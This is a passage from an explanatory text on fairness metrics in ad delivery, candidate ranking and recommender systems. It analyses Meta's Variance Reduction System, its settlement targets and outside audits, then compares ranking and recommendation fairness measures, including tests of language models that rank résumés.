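Meta could entirely exclude a group that makes up 10% of the eligible audience and give its impressions to everyone else, and the ad would still pass, because the variance would be ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%. Keeping every relative selection rate at or above 0.8 would require a variance threshold of about 5.6% for two equal groups, and about 1.8% when one of two groups makes up a tenth of the audience.

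A synthetic audience that Guidehouse built from a survey of Meta users was 10.3% African American. An ad shown to that audience could meet the 10% threshold even if African Americans received only 0.3% of its impressions.

Variance also has no sign, so under-serving Black users by 9 points counts the same as over-serving them by 9 points. Meta could under-serve the same group in every housing ad and still report every ad as within the threshold. And because Meta measures sex and race separately, the metric can miss disparities that affect combinations of the two, just as separate checks of hiring rates can. An ad that only white men and Black women see may have zero variance on both measures.

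### How the system adjusts bids

Whenever a user is about to reach an ad slot, Meta holds an auction among the ads that target this user. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. It can skew delivery even when the targeting is unbiased, because an ad wins more auctions for users with a higher predicted chance of clicking.

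The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid part of the total value. Suppose a housing ad scores 0.8 for bid times action rate and 0.1 for quality, and a rival ad has a total value of 1.0. The housing ad loses with 0.9. A multiplier of 1.2 raises its total to 0.96 + 0.1 = 1.06, and it wins. Meta runs the adjustment in a loop:

1. The ad starts without any adjustment until it has had a set number of impressions, k.
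2. Meta counts these impressions by group, adds random noise to protect privacy, and compares the shares with the eligible ratios.
3. In each later auction, a trained controller decides whether to raise the bid for the user in question.
4. After every further k impressions, Meta measures again and updates the controller's information.

The controller is a neural network that Meta trains by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The controller for gender gains a point for each impression shown to the under-served gender and loses a point for each shown to the other. If women are under-served and receive 10 of the next 15 impressions, the reward is 10 − 5 = 5. A separate controller handles race, and a fixed set of rules combines the two, since showing an ad to one more person can improve the balance by race but worsen it by gender.

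The controller's inputs are which groups the ad has under-served so far and a list of numbers that summarises the user's past behaviour on the platform. It never receives the user's gender or race, but Meta acknowledges that the summaries probably correlate with both. The method depends on this correlation, because raising bids for some users changes the make-up of the audience only if the summaries differ between groups.

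Ads with few impressions are harder to correct. In Meta's illustration, the system can adjust delivery once every 15 impressions (k = 15), which allows 1,000 adjustments for an ad with 15,000 impressions but only ten for an ad with 150. A lower k would allow more adjustments, but the counts would reveal more about individual users.

### Targets and reported results

Meta does not have to keep every ad below the thresholds. The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold. The targets rose in steps during 2023 and then stayed fixed. The table gives the final targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, with the coverage that Guidehouse verified in three reporting periods:

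| Variance threshold | Final target | May–August 2023 | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.1% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in all three periods, including the slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 impressions.

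This evidence is weaker than it looks. Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays for its work, though the Justice Department had to consent. Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's exactly. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the accuracy of the totals. Guidehouse tested the earlier steps by comparing its own calculations with Meta's on artificial data.

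Those tests show how much the results depend on the method of estimating race. Coverage at the 10% threshold was 73.7% with Meta's method and 81.4% when Guidehouse assigned people to a racial group only if the probability was at least 60%. Meta's privacy noise may explain part of the difference. Guidehouse considers a 50% cutoff reasonable because it is common practice, but the difference of nearly 8 points is larger than the margin by which Meta met its 10% race target in any of the three periods.

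Meta estimates the eligible ratio from a sample of up to 6,000 users per ad. The March edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that about a tenth of the samples in late 2023 contained less than three-quarters of the users Meta had requested. Guidehouse calculated that the shortfall could not have changed the result. The October edition still reports some undersized samples and again finds their possible effect smaller than Meta's margin.

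Imana and colleagues object to the coverage targets because an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. The targets allow up to 19% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions to exceed a 10% variance by race, and Meta could choose which ones. To illustrate how many impressions those ads could account for, they examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of these ads had 78.9% of the impressions.

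Nothing suggests that Meta has exempted its largest advertisers. The system has more chances to correct a large ad than a small one, and in the October 2024 results, coverage by race was higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions (85.5%) than for all ads with at least 300 (83.8%). But the published figures group ads with 2,000 impressions together with ads with 2 million, so they don't rule out such an exemption. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for ads of different sizes.

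### An outside test with paired ads

Imana and colleagues also tested the system without Meta's help. Meta applies the system to any ad that an advertiser declares as housing, so they ran each ad twice, once declared as housing and once not. An undeclared housing ad would break Meta's rules, so they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. They expected the hair ad to reach mostly Black women and the golf ad to reach mostly white men.

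Imana and colleagues drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and gender. Every audience contained 7,500 each of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see an ad but not their race, so the researchers chose Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, and inferred race from the region. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. Six ads, two attributes (race and gender) and three repetitions made 36 pairs.

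The system reduced variance by race. Without it, variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs measured for race. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

These figures may make the system look slightly more effective than it is. Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues estimated it as the average make-up of the ads that ran with the system on, which pulls the baseline towards those ads. But they checked how many people on their lists Meta had matched to accounts, and the matched audience was 43% Black and 45% male. This is very close to the estimates of 42% and 45%, so the baseline is probably about right.

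The system was much less effective for employment and credit ads than for housing ads. With the system off, 60–65% of the hair ad's impressions went to Black users. The share was 43–44% when Imana and colleagues declared it as a housing ad, and 55–60% when they declared it as an employment or credit ad. The settlement sets no targets for employment and credit, and Meta has not published any of its own.

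Ads with the system on also reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. The two figures reflect the same effect, since a fixed budget reaches fewer people when each one costs more. Meta had written that the multipliers do not necessarily change what advertisers pay, because the price also depends on competing ads, but in these tests the price rose. The two copies of each ad ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other. Different competition may therefore explain some of the difference in individual pairs, though it should mostly average out over the 36 pairs.

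### Levelling down, and impressions against people

A company can close a gap by giving the worse-off group more or by giving the better-off group less. The second way is called levelling down, and nobody gains from it. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and men receive 600 impressions of an ad and women 400. Showing the ad another 200 times to women brings the variance from 10% to zero. Showing it 200 fewer times to men also brings the variance to zero, but no woman is better off.

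No limit on total variation can prevent this, because the distance depends only on shares, not on the total. The same is true of the four-fifths rule and of every criterion that requires only equal rates. Losing an impression is a harm only if the ad offers something worth having.

Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair ad. As they expected, the system reduced the number of Black users and of women who saw the ad. But in four of the six pairs, fewer people in the other group saw it too. In a fifth, substantially fewer people in one group saw it, without a corresponding increase in the other. These results show that the makeup of an ad's audience can move towards its target while fewer people in every group see the ad, but six pairs with a single ad are not enough to estimate how often this happens on Facebook.

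The metric also counts impressions, although the number of people who learn of an opportunity usually matters more. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is zero. Counting people instead, it would be about 49%, because 100 of the 101 viewers are men. A limit on the distance between impression shares cannot exclude such cases, because the shares don't reflect how many impressions went to the same person.

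Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by the number of people reached and requiring that the system not reduce total impressions. Ebadolahi's minimum standards for ad delivery include similar points.

### Splitting the budget by group

To test whether the higher cost was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 ad under Meta's system. Across 36 comparisons, the split budget nearly always reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person.

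The result shows that the extra cost comes from Meta's implementation rather than from balanced delivery itself. Splitting budgets may still not work for all housing ads, because equal budgets may not buy equal numbers of impressions, and an advertiser with more than a few groups would have to divide the money into very small amounts. Imana and colleagues present the method as an example rather than a finished solution.

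Advertisers usually do not know the race of their audience, and Meta's rules prevent them from targeting housing ads by gender. Imana and colleagues therefore suggest that Meta split budgets for advertisers, using the estimates of race it already makes. But Meta designed those estimates to describe large groups of impressions, and it deliberately avoids labelling individual users. To run separate budgets, it would have to assign each user to a group. The budgets would also be explicitly based on race, and the Justice Department might now oppose that, given the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion on hiring.

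### Meta's case for its design

Meta argues that the eligible audience is a suitable baseline because advertisers can no longer target housing ads by gender, age or ZIP code. The targeting choices they still have, such as region, mostly reflect whom they can serve. The baseline also does not depend on the algorithms that rank ads, so a skew in those algorithms shows up as variance.

According to Timmaraju and colleagues, the metric roughly measures equal opportunity if one sees everyone in the target audience as qualified for the ad. If one sees targeting as only a rough guess at who might be interested, the metric measures demographic parity within that audience.

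The main argument against the baseline, which Meta raises, is that people in the eligible audience may differ in how much an ad interests them. Comparisons of hiring rates under employment law take qualifications into account, and lenders may consider an applicant's finances. If one group is much less interested in a type of job, showing the ad evenly across groups could displace ads that its members would rather see. For example, the system made the hair product ad less likely to reach the people it was probably meant for.

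Meta also argues against adjusting for interest in housing because past discrimination has shaped where people live and what they look for, so a model that predicts clicks accurately can reproduce the effects of that discrimination. Hardt and colleagues disagree with Foulds and colleagues on the same question about unequal qualifications. In practice, the system follows the approach of Foulds and colleagues, because it is trained to reduce variance whatever the cause. Meta explains that it would be very difficult to separate demographic patterns from random noise, competing ads and sudden changes in traffic.

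The second part of Meta's case is privacy. Privacy and civil rights experts had advised the company not to collect or infer the race of individual users. Following this advice ruled out simpler methods, and the noise Meta adds to the counts makes the system somewhat less effective. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) lists this tension between privacy and effectiveness among the questions the company had not settled. Imana and colleagues are not convinced that the noise is necessary. Anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can estimate race in the same way using a public method, and Meta has not published how much noise it adds.

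Finally, Meta warns that advertisers may move to platforms without such a system if costs are high enough. This is also an argument against the current design, since Imana and colleagues measured a 12% rise in cost per person.

### After June 2026

When the Department of Justice and Meta agreed on the coverage targets, the department announced that a federal court would oversee the system under the settlement until 27 June 2026. That date has passed, and there seems to be no public record of an extension, so the settlement probably no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or report on them.

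It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. In June 2026 Meta still required advertisers to declare housing ads and restricted how they could target them. Meta still treated housing ads as a special category in September 2026, according to a help page archived by the page tracker ConductAtlas (2026). But the targeting restrictions are older than the Variance Reduction System and could continue without it. Researchers could find out by repeating the paired-ad test, which needs only an ordinary advertiser's account and a small budget.

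## Ranked lists of candidates

A recruiter who searches a hiring site sees a ranked list, where the top candidates receive far more attention than the rest. Each candidate's outcome is a rank, whereas an advertisement is either shown to a user or not. A group's selection distribution therefore gives the probability that one of its members holds each rank.

### Six candidates

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) describes a website that ranks three men and three women for a software engineering job. The men's relevance is 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the women's is 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the candidate relevant. Sorting by relevance is best for employers and puts all three men first.

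Exposure is the attention a candidate receives. Singh and Joachims use the same attention weights as the job-site example, which for six ranks are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, so the women receive 45% less, although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower. Singh and Joachims put the shortfall at 30%, but their weights give 45%. They also point out that the 0.03 difference in relevance could come entirely from 3% of employers being biased against women.

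If men and women alternate, starting with a man, the averages are much closer, at 0.63 and 0.47. Total variation distance does not reflect this improvement. When the men come first, they have probability 1/3 at each of ranks 1, 2 and 3, and the women have probability 1/3 at each of ranks 4, 5 and 6, so half the sum of the six absolute differences is 1. The distance is also 1 for the alternating list and for any other fixed ranking, because each rank holds only one person and so can't be shared by both groups. For the same reason, the ratio distance is infinite for every fixed ranking.

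Kolmogorov distance does separate the two lists. Let M_k be the share of the men who rank in the top k, and W_k the share of the women. The gaps M_k − W_k are:

| Ranking | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | Kolmogorov distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M M M W W W | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| M W M W M W | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

### What the Kolmogorov distance limits

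By definition, no top-k gap exceeds the Kolmogorov distance d. For example, if an employer interviews the top k candidates, the men's and women's interview rates differ by at most d, whatever k is.

The distance also limits the exposure gap for any weights v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ v_n. Falling weights are again a constant plus a weighted sum of cut-offs, and the cut-off at k counts for v_k − v_(k+1), so

men's average exposure − women's average exposure = Σ (v_k − v_(k+1))(M_k − W_k), summed over k = 1 to n − 1.

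No gap is larger than d, and the drops in weight add up to v₁ − v_n, so the exposure gap is at most (v₁ − v_n)d.

Another common measure is the chance P that a randomly chosen man outranks a randomly chosen woman, which is one half if neither group has an advantage. Suppose the list contains m men and w women. On average, a woman has (w − 1)/2 women and mP men above her, and a man has (m − 1)/2 men and w(1 − P) women above him. Subtracting one total from the other gives

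women's average rank − men's average rank = n(P − ½).

A person's rank also equals n minus the number of cut-offs that they make, counting the cut-offs from 1 to n − 1. The difference between the average ranks is therefore the sum of the gaps M_k − W_k, and

P − ½ = (1/n) Σ (M_k − W_k).

This sum has n − 1 terms of size at most d, so P differs from one half by at most (n − 1)d/n, which is less than d.

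Both six-candidate rankings respect these limits:

| | Men first | Limit | Alternating | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest top-k gap | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Exposure gap | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| P − ½ | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The last two limits are somewhat loose because they are calculated as if the gap were at its largest at every cut-off. But if employers give full attention to the top three candidates and none to the others, the exposure gap is exactly d in both lists. In general, d is the largest exposure gap that any falling attention curve with values between 0 and 1 can produce.

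Earthmover distance, measured in rank steps, is the sum of the sizes of all the gaps, so it lies between d and (n − 1)d. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves similar bounds between the two distances in a more general setting.

### An unknown attention curve

An outside auditor usually does not know how attention falls with rank, and the choice of curve can reverse the result. In the order M W W W M M, men have the higher average exposure under the logarithmic weights (0.58 against 0.52), but a random man outranks a random woman only a third of the time. If attention halves at each rank, men receive more of it in total (1.09 against 0.88), but if it falls by a fifth at each rank, women do (1.95 against 1.74). The men are ahead at the first cut-off and the women at later ones, so a steep curve favours the men and a flatter one favours the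 women. The choice of curve cannot reverse the result if one group is level or ahead at every cut-off. The Kolmogorov distance of this list is 2/3, which limits the gap under every curve but does not show which group is disadvantaged.

In *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation in Ranked Lists*, Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) criticise the logarithmic curve for falling too slowly. In a list of 100, it gives the last eight results more attention in total than the first. They prefer a geometric curve, which falls by a constant factor at each rank, and test whether any steepness would make a given list fair. They count a list as fair if a group's share of attention is within one standard error of its share of the list.

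Sapiezynski and colleagues applied this test to 412 lists of at least 100 candidates from a résumé search engine. About 8% of the lists failed under every curve, more often to the disadvantage of women than of men. All the lists passed when they widened the margin to two standard errors. The test favours the search engine because it uses the most forgiving curve for each list. When they instead assumed that recruiters view between 10% and 50% of the results on average, lists under-represented women more often than men at every steepness they tried. They present these results as a demonstration of the method rather than an audit of the site.

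### Randomised rankings

No single ranking of the six candidates can have a Kolmogorov distance below 1/3, because the person in first place already creates a gap of that size. A site can achieve a smaller distance by showing different rankings to different employers.

Singh and Joachims represent a randomized ranking policy as a table of the probabilities that each candidate appears at each rank. Each row and column must add up to 1. Expected usefulness to employers and each group's average exposure are both linear in these probabilities, so a linear program can find the most useful policy that gives the groups equal average exposure. A standard decomposition then turns the table into a list of ordinary rankings, at most 26 for six candidates, each with a probability of being shown.

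In the six-candidate example, equal exposure lowers usefulness by only 0.4%. One optimal policy shows half of the employers the ranking M W M W M W and the other half W M W M W M. Every rank then has probability 1/6 for both groups, so all four distances are zero. Total variation becomes informative once rankings are random, because both groups can appear at the same rank.

Equal exposure does not guarantee this result, however. Another policy shows W M M W M W to about 64% of employers and M W M W M W to the other 36%. It also equalises exposure and is exactly as useful, because women are ranked first more often, which makes up for their lower positions further down. But both lists have two men and one woman in the top three, so the Kolmogorov distance is 1/3 and an employer who interviews the top three always sees twice as many men as women. This policy would meet a limit on the exposure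 gap but fail a limit on d. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) avoids part of this problem by training a ranking model to reduce exposure gaps within the top K instead of over the whole list.

The three limits from the Kolmogorov distance still hold for random rankings if M_k and W_k are averages over the lists shown. P is then the average chance that a man outranks a woman in the same list. But these averages can hide extreme lists. If half of the employers see M M M W W W and half see W W W M M M, every distance is zero, yet each employer who interviews the top three people meets only one gender. This matters most when employers differ, for instance if the ones who see the men first pay better. An auditor should also check the distances for each kind of employer.

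Singh and Joachims suggest using the user's identity to choose the random ranking, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same list. This makes the site easier to use, but an employer who gets an unbalanced list keeps seeing it.

### Exposure in proportion to relevance

Like demographic parity in other settings, equal exposure has the drawback of ignoring qualifications. If the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the optimal policy would still place them as high as before, and employers would find an unsuitable candidate at roughly every second rank.

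Singh and Joachims offer two alternatives. The first requires each group's exposure to be proportional to its average relevance. When the site ranks the men first, they receive 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women, and the constraint brings this ratio to 1. The second applies the same requirement to expected clicks, which depend on both exposure and relevance. Limiting d does not ensure that either requirement is met. At d = 0 both groups have the same exposure, so the group with lower average relevance receives more exposure per unit of relevance.

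*Equity of Attention* (2018) applies the idea to individuals. Over a series of rankings, each person's total attention should match their total relevance, and the measure of unfairness is the sum of the absolute differences:

unfairness = Σ |attention of person i − relevance of person i|.

If total attention and total relevance are each scaled to 1, the sum of the absolute differences between each person's attention and relevance is twice the total variation distance between the two distributions. Total variation is useful here because it compares attention with relevance for the same people, instead of comparing the ranks of two groups, which can never share a rank.

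Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Query*, object that equal averages can hide different risks. Two equally relevant people can receive the same average attention over a series of searches, even if one receives a steady amount and the other's varies widely. They therefore compare the whole distribution of attention each person receives with the distribution of that person's relevance, and report the largest divergence for any person. For a class of divergences, they prove that a group's unfairness is at most the largest unfairness of any individual. Limiting the individual measure therefore limits the unfairness of every group, including groups that the auditor has not defined.

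They also question whether attention is always a benefit. Exposure harms a dentist who appears at the top of a search for bad dentists. A metric that counts all attention as good can make a harmful set of rankings look fair.

### Metrics built from the top-k gaps

*A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) divides ranking metrics into group, exposure and pairwise measures. The group measures mostly compare the make-up of the top k with a target. Yang and Stoyanovich introduced three of them in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (2016). If p is the women's share of the whole list and s_k is their share of the top k, the three measures compare these shares in different ways:

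- rND uses the difference, |s_k − p|.
- rRD uses the difference between the ratios of women to men, |s_k/(1 − s_k) − p/(1 − p)|.
- rKL uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the top k's make-up from that of the whole list.

Each measure is usually calculated at k = 10, 20, 30 and so on, divided by log₂ k to give the top of the list more weight, added up, and scaled to a maximum of 1.

The make-up of the top k depends on the gap between M_k and W_k in the same way as Meta's variance metric for housing ads depends on the gap between selection rates. With the top k in place of an ad's audience, and k/n as the overall selection rate, the earlier formula gives

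s_k − p = p(1 − p)(n/k)(W_k − M_k).

The size of this difference is also the total variation distance between the make-up of the top k and that of the list.

The main metrics therefore differ in how they combine the same gaps:

| Metric | Use of the gaps M_k − W_k | Men first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov distance | Largest size | 1 | 0.33 |
| Top-k gap, k = 3 | One gap | 1 | 0.33 |
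| Exposure difference | Sum, weighted by the drop in attention after rank k | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Pairwise, P − ½ | Sum, each gap weighted by 1/n | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Difference in make-up (as in rND), k = 3 | Size of the gap, times p(1 − p)n/k | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Divergence in make-up (as in rKL), k = 3 | Roughly the square of the difference in make-up | 0.69 | 0.06 |

The factor n/k shows the main weakness of the Kolmogorov limit. Suppose the first ten people on a list of 500 men and 500 women are all men, and the groups are mixed evenly after that. The top ten contains 2% of the men and none of the women, so d can be as low as 0.02. But a recruiter who reads only ten profiles sees no women. The women's share of the top ten is 0.50 below their share of the list, because 0.25 × 0.02 × 1,000/10 = 0.50.

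Where employers look only at the top of a long list, an auditor should measure the make-up of the top directly or compare the selection rates M_k and W_k as a ratio. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) takes the second approach to test software that ranks applicants. The paper changes applicants' demographic details, records how many stay in the top K, and applies the four-fifths rule to those retention rates. It also compares equally qualified applicants within the top K, as equal opportunity requires.

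### Do the metrics agree?

Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021), in *Measuring Group Advantage*, conclude that improving one of the main parity metrics improves the others. They assume that bias runs in the same direction down the whole list, meaning that an advantaged group's chance of holding a given rank never rises from one rank to the next one down, and a disadvantaged group's chance never falls.

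They prove that, under these assumptions, rND, rRD, rKL, exposure difference and pairwise parity all reach their best value at the same point, where neither group has an advantage. They also prove that the first four rise and fall together as a group's advantage changes. This proof excludes pairwise parity because it changes in jumps, but pairwise parity followed the same pattern in simulations. Skew, the logarithm of s_k/p, is an exception. It becomes negative when a group is under-represented, so minimising it would make the under-representation worse.

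The top-k gaps explain this agreement. If bias favours the same group throughout the list, that group is level or ahead at every cut-off. The gaps then cannot cancel, so any weighted sum of them is zero only if every gap with a positive weight is zero. In the order M W W W M M, the gaps change sign, and the exposure and pairwise metrics put different groups ahead.

Kuhlman and colleagues tested their assumptions on experts' weekly rankings of American football quarterbacks, grouped by conference. In 10 of 15 weeks, the rankings did not differ significantly from a pattern that fits the assumptions. This is weak support, because small samples make real departures hard to detect, and the rankings still differed significantly in the other five weeks.

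Metrics that show the same direction of bias can still differ on its severity. In simulations where 20% of candidates belonged to the protected group and all of them ranked last, rND, rKL and exposure difference gave scores of around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the pairwise metric gave 1. In a list of eight men and two women, for example, if both women rank last, their share of the top two is 0 instead of 0.2, a difference of 0.2. If both rank first, their share is 1, a difference of 0.8. Scaling by the largest possible value therefore makes the exclusion of the minority look mild. Kolmogorov distance is 1 in both cases, as is the pairwise metric once scaled. Kuhlman and colleagues recommend the pairwise metric for measuring bias, especially against a minority.

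In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2023), Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues checked 11 metrics against 13 desirable properties. The three make-up metrics satisfied only one property, having a fixed range. Only the pairwise metric kept the same extreme values for lists of any length and groups of any size. The extreme values of exposure difference change, which makes its values hard to compare between lists. A list that ranks 50 men above 50 women is as unequal as possible, but its gap in average exposure is about 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the six alternating candidates.

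The pairwise metric is flawed in a different way because it depends only on average ranks. A swap between ranks 1 and 2 changes it as much as a swap between ranks 99 and 100, whereas exposure difference gives the top ranks more weight. Schumacher and colleagues also note that the pairwise metric does not apply when a system retrieves only part of the population, and they find exposure metrics more suitable in that case.

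Kolmogorov distance always has a maximum of 1, but it does not depend on where in the list the largest gap occurs, and it is above zero even for random lists. For 40 men and 40 women in random order, it averages just under 0.2. A single value of 0.2 from such a list is therefore no evidence of bias, and an auditor should average M_k and W_k over many lists before calculating the distance.

The results are less consistent on real search and recommendation data. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, used several metrics to order competing systems by fairness in one experiment on book recommendations and three on searches for academic papers. Metrics that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in another. They excluded the make-up metrics because of missing group data. With cut-offs at every tenth rank, these metrics score any list with fewer than ten items of known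 group as perfectly fair.

These results are consistent with Kuhlman and colleagues' theorem, because Raj and Ekstrand included metrics with different goals, such as equal exposure and exposure in proportion to relevance, which need not produce the same order. Two of the four experiments also compared only four or five systems, too few for a reliable measure of agreement. But the results show that a developer who improves a system's score on one ranking metric cannot assume that its scores on the others will also improve.

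More recent work on recommender systems supports that caution. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) reports that some fairness metrics stay close to 0, the score for perfect fairness, however unfair the recommendations are. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that no measure of fairness between individual users reliably ranks models in the same order as a measure of fairness between groups of users.

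### Tests of language models that rank résumés

Fairness is simpler to test when candidates are equally qualified, because differences in relevance cannot explain a gap between groups. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan, in which three language models ranked sets of 80 equally qualified candidates of different races and genders. The study covered nine occupations and used 39,814 pairings of a job description with a candidate set, producing about 9 million data points. Wilson and Caliskan averaged their fairness metrics over job descriptions for each model or occupation. Averaging can hide severe results for particular jobs and can cancel out gaps in opposite directions, so the re-analysis also reports how severe the consequences are.

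*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) tested whether language models can identify the better candidate. Many models did not consistently choose the more qualified résumé. When candidates were equally qualified, the models often picked one instead of declining to choose, and they selected demographic groups at different rates, sometimes favouring historically marginalised candidates. These errors also undermine fairness rules that tie exposure to relevance, because a site can allocate exposure exactly in proportion to a model's relevance scores and still treat equally qualified people differently if the scores are wrong.

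## Recommendations that differ between groups of users

A ranked list affects the people who read it as well as the people or items on it. A job site may show women and men different jobs, and a film site may serve one gender's taste better than the other's. Here the groups consist of users, and a group's selection distribution gives the share of its recommendations that goes to each item.

### Comparing the items that each group sees

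Exposure total variation is the total variation distance between two groups' shares. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.bias.metrics._recommender*, part of a software library for bias testing, includes an example with ten users and four items, in which each user sees one item:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (4 users) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Group B (6 users) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

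The total variation distance is 0.25. The library also calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.23 from group A to group B and infinite in the other direction, because group A never sees item 3. Holistic AI's documentation page *Recommender Systems* gives the total variation formula with an extra factor equal to the number of items, which would turn 0.25 into 1. The code does not apply this factor.

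The estimate is unreliable when there are few users or many items. In the example, two users have more than one top-scoring item, and breaking these ties differently could lower the distance to 0.17 or raise it to 0.42. If two groups of 50 users see ten items each, and the system picks each user's items at random from a catalogue of 1,000, the measured distance will be about 0.67 on average, although the true distributions are identical. This average drops to about 0.08 if the auditor first sorts the items into ten equally large categories.

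A significance test can help separate real differences from such noise. In *Recommendation or Discrimination?*, Khaziev, Casavant and colleagues (2019) propose one for what they call distribution parity. They study a search engine that finds clothes similar to those in a photo, and they define groups by the skin tone of the person in the photo rather than by the user. The engine may also match the wearer's skin tone. Distribution parity requires the results to have the same mix of skin tones as the catalogue, whatever the skin tone in the query.

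Khaziev and colleagues build a table with one row for each skin tone in the query and one more row for the catalogue. The columns count the skin tones in the top results. A chi-squared test checks whether all rows have the same distribution, and follow-up tests examine each tone separately. The same test works for user-side parity if the rows are groups of users and the columns are categories of items.

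They applied it to 51,740 fashion photos, with six results per query, and found a significant bias for all six skin tones. In results for queries with the darkest tone, that tone appeared 8.41 times as often as in the catalogue. The ratio for the most common tone was 1.10. The increases in percentage points were similar, from about 0.5% to 4% for the darkest tone and from 41% to 45% for the most common. Total variation would therefore miss most of the difference between the two ratios, as it does when hiring rates are low.

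The catalogue contains several photos of the same garment on the same person, which probably inflates these ratios. A smaller catalogue of 1,812 dresses seen from the front gave similar ratios for the common tones, but it had only two photos with the darkest tone. In simulations, the overall test needed about 400 to 600 photos to detect a violation of the four-fifths rule reliably.

### Two quantities behind most metrics

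Amigó, Deldjoo and colleagues, in *A Unifying and General Account of Fairness Measurement in Recommender Systems*, review more than 40 fairness metrics and propose to replace most of them with two quantities from information theory. Let φ(u, i) be the exposure that the system gives item i to user u, and ψ(u, i) the item's usefulness to that user. Their product is the effective exposure. Dividing exposure or effective exposure by its total over all user-item pairs gives a probability distribution, which shows the share that goes to any group of users or items.

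The first quantity, inequity, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the groups' actual shares from their target shares. Suppose women are 40% of a job site's users but receive 30% of the effective exposure. The result depends on the target:

| Target | Women's target share | Inequity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for the two groups | 0.50 | 0.082 |
| In proportion to group size | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| In proportion to usefulness, if 30% of it is women's | 0.30 | 0 |

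The value of 0.022 looks small, but it means that the average woman receives 36% less useful exposure than the average man.

The other quantity, dependence, is the mutual information between user groups and item groups. It detects differences in what groups are recommended even when the totals are equal. For example, men and women might each receive half of a site's exposure, as might managerial and administrative jobs. If the target is equal shares, inequity is zero for both users and jobs. But if 60% of men's recommendations and 40% of women's are for managerial jobs, the mutual information is 0.020. The total variation distance between the two groups is 0.20, and the limit derived earlier from mutual information also rounds to 0.20.

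Amigó and colleagues obtain 18 metrics by varying the groups, the benefit and the target. These metrics do not reproduce the values of the older ones. For example, the difference between two groups' average effectiveness is zero exactly when the corresponding divergence is zero, but otherwise the two may rank systems differently. Amigó and colleagues name two notions of fairness that do not fit this approach. Individual fairness needs a measure of similarity between people, as in the proposal by Dwork and colleagues. Fairness through unawareness concerns whether a system uses an attribute such as gender during training, which its output does not show.

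The framework's 18 metrics also cannot detect levelling down, because dividing by the total removes all information about its size. If a site halves the useful exposure of every user, its score on every metric stays the same.

### Category gaps that cancel

A comparison of overall benefit has a weakness even when the benefit is measured well. Suppose a job site's recommendations have these average utilities on a scale from 0 to 1:

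| Jobs | Women | Men | Gap (women − men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | 0.35 | 0.25 | +0.10 |
| Managerial | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Other | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

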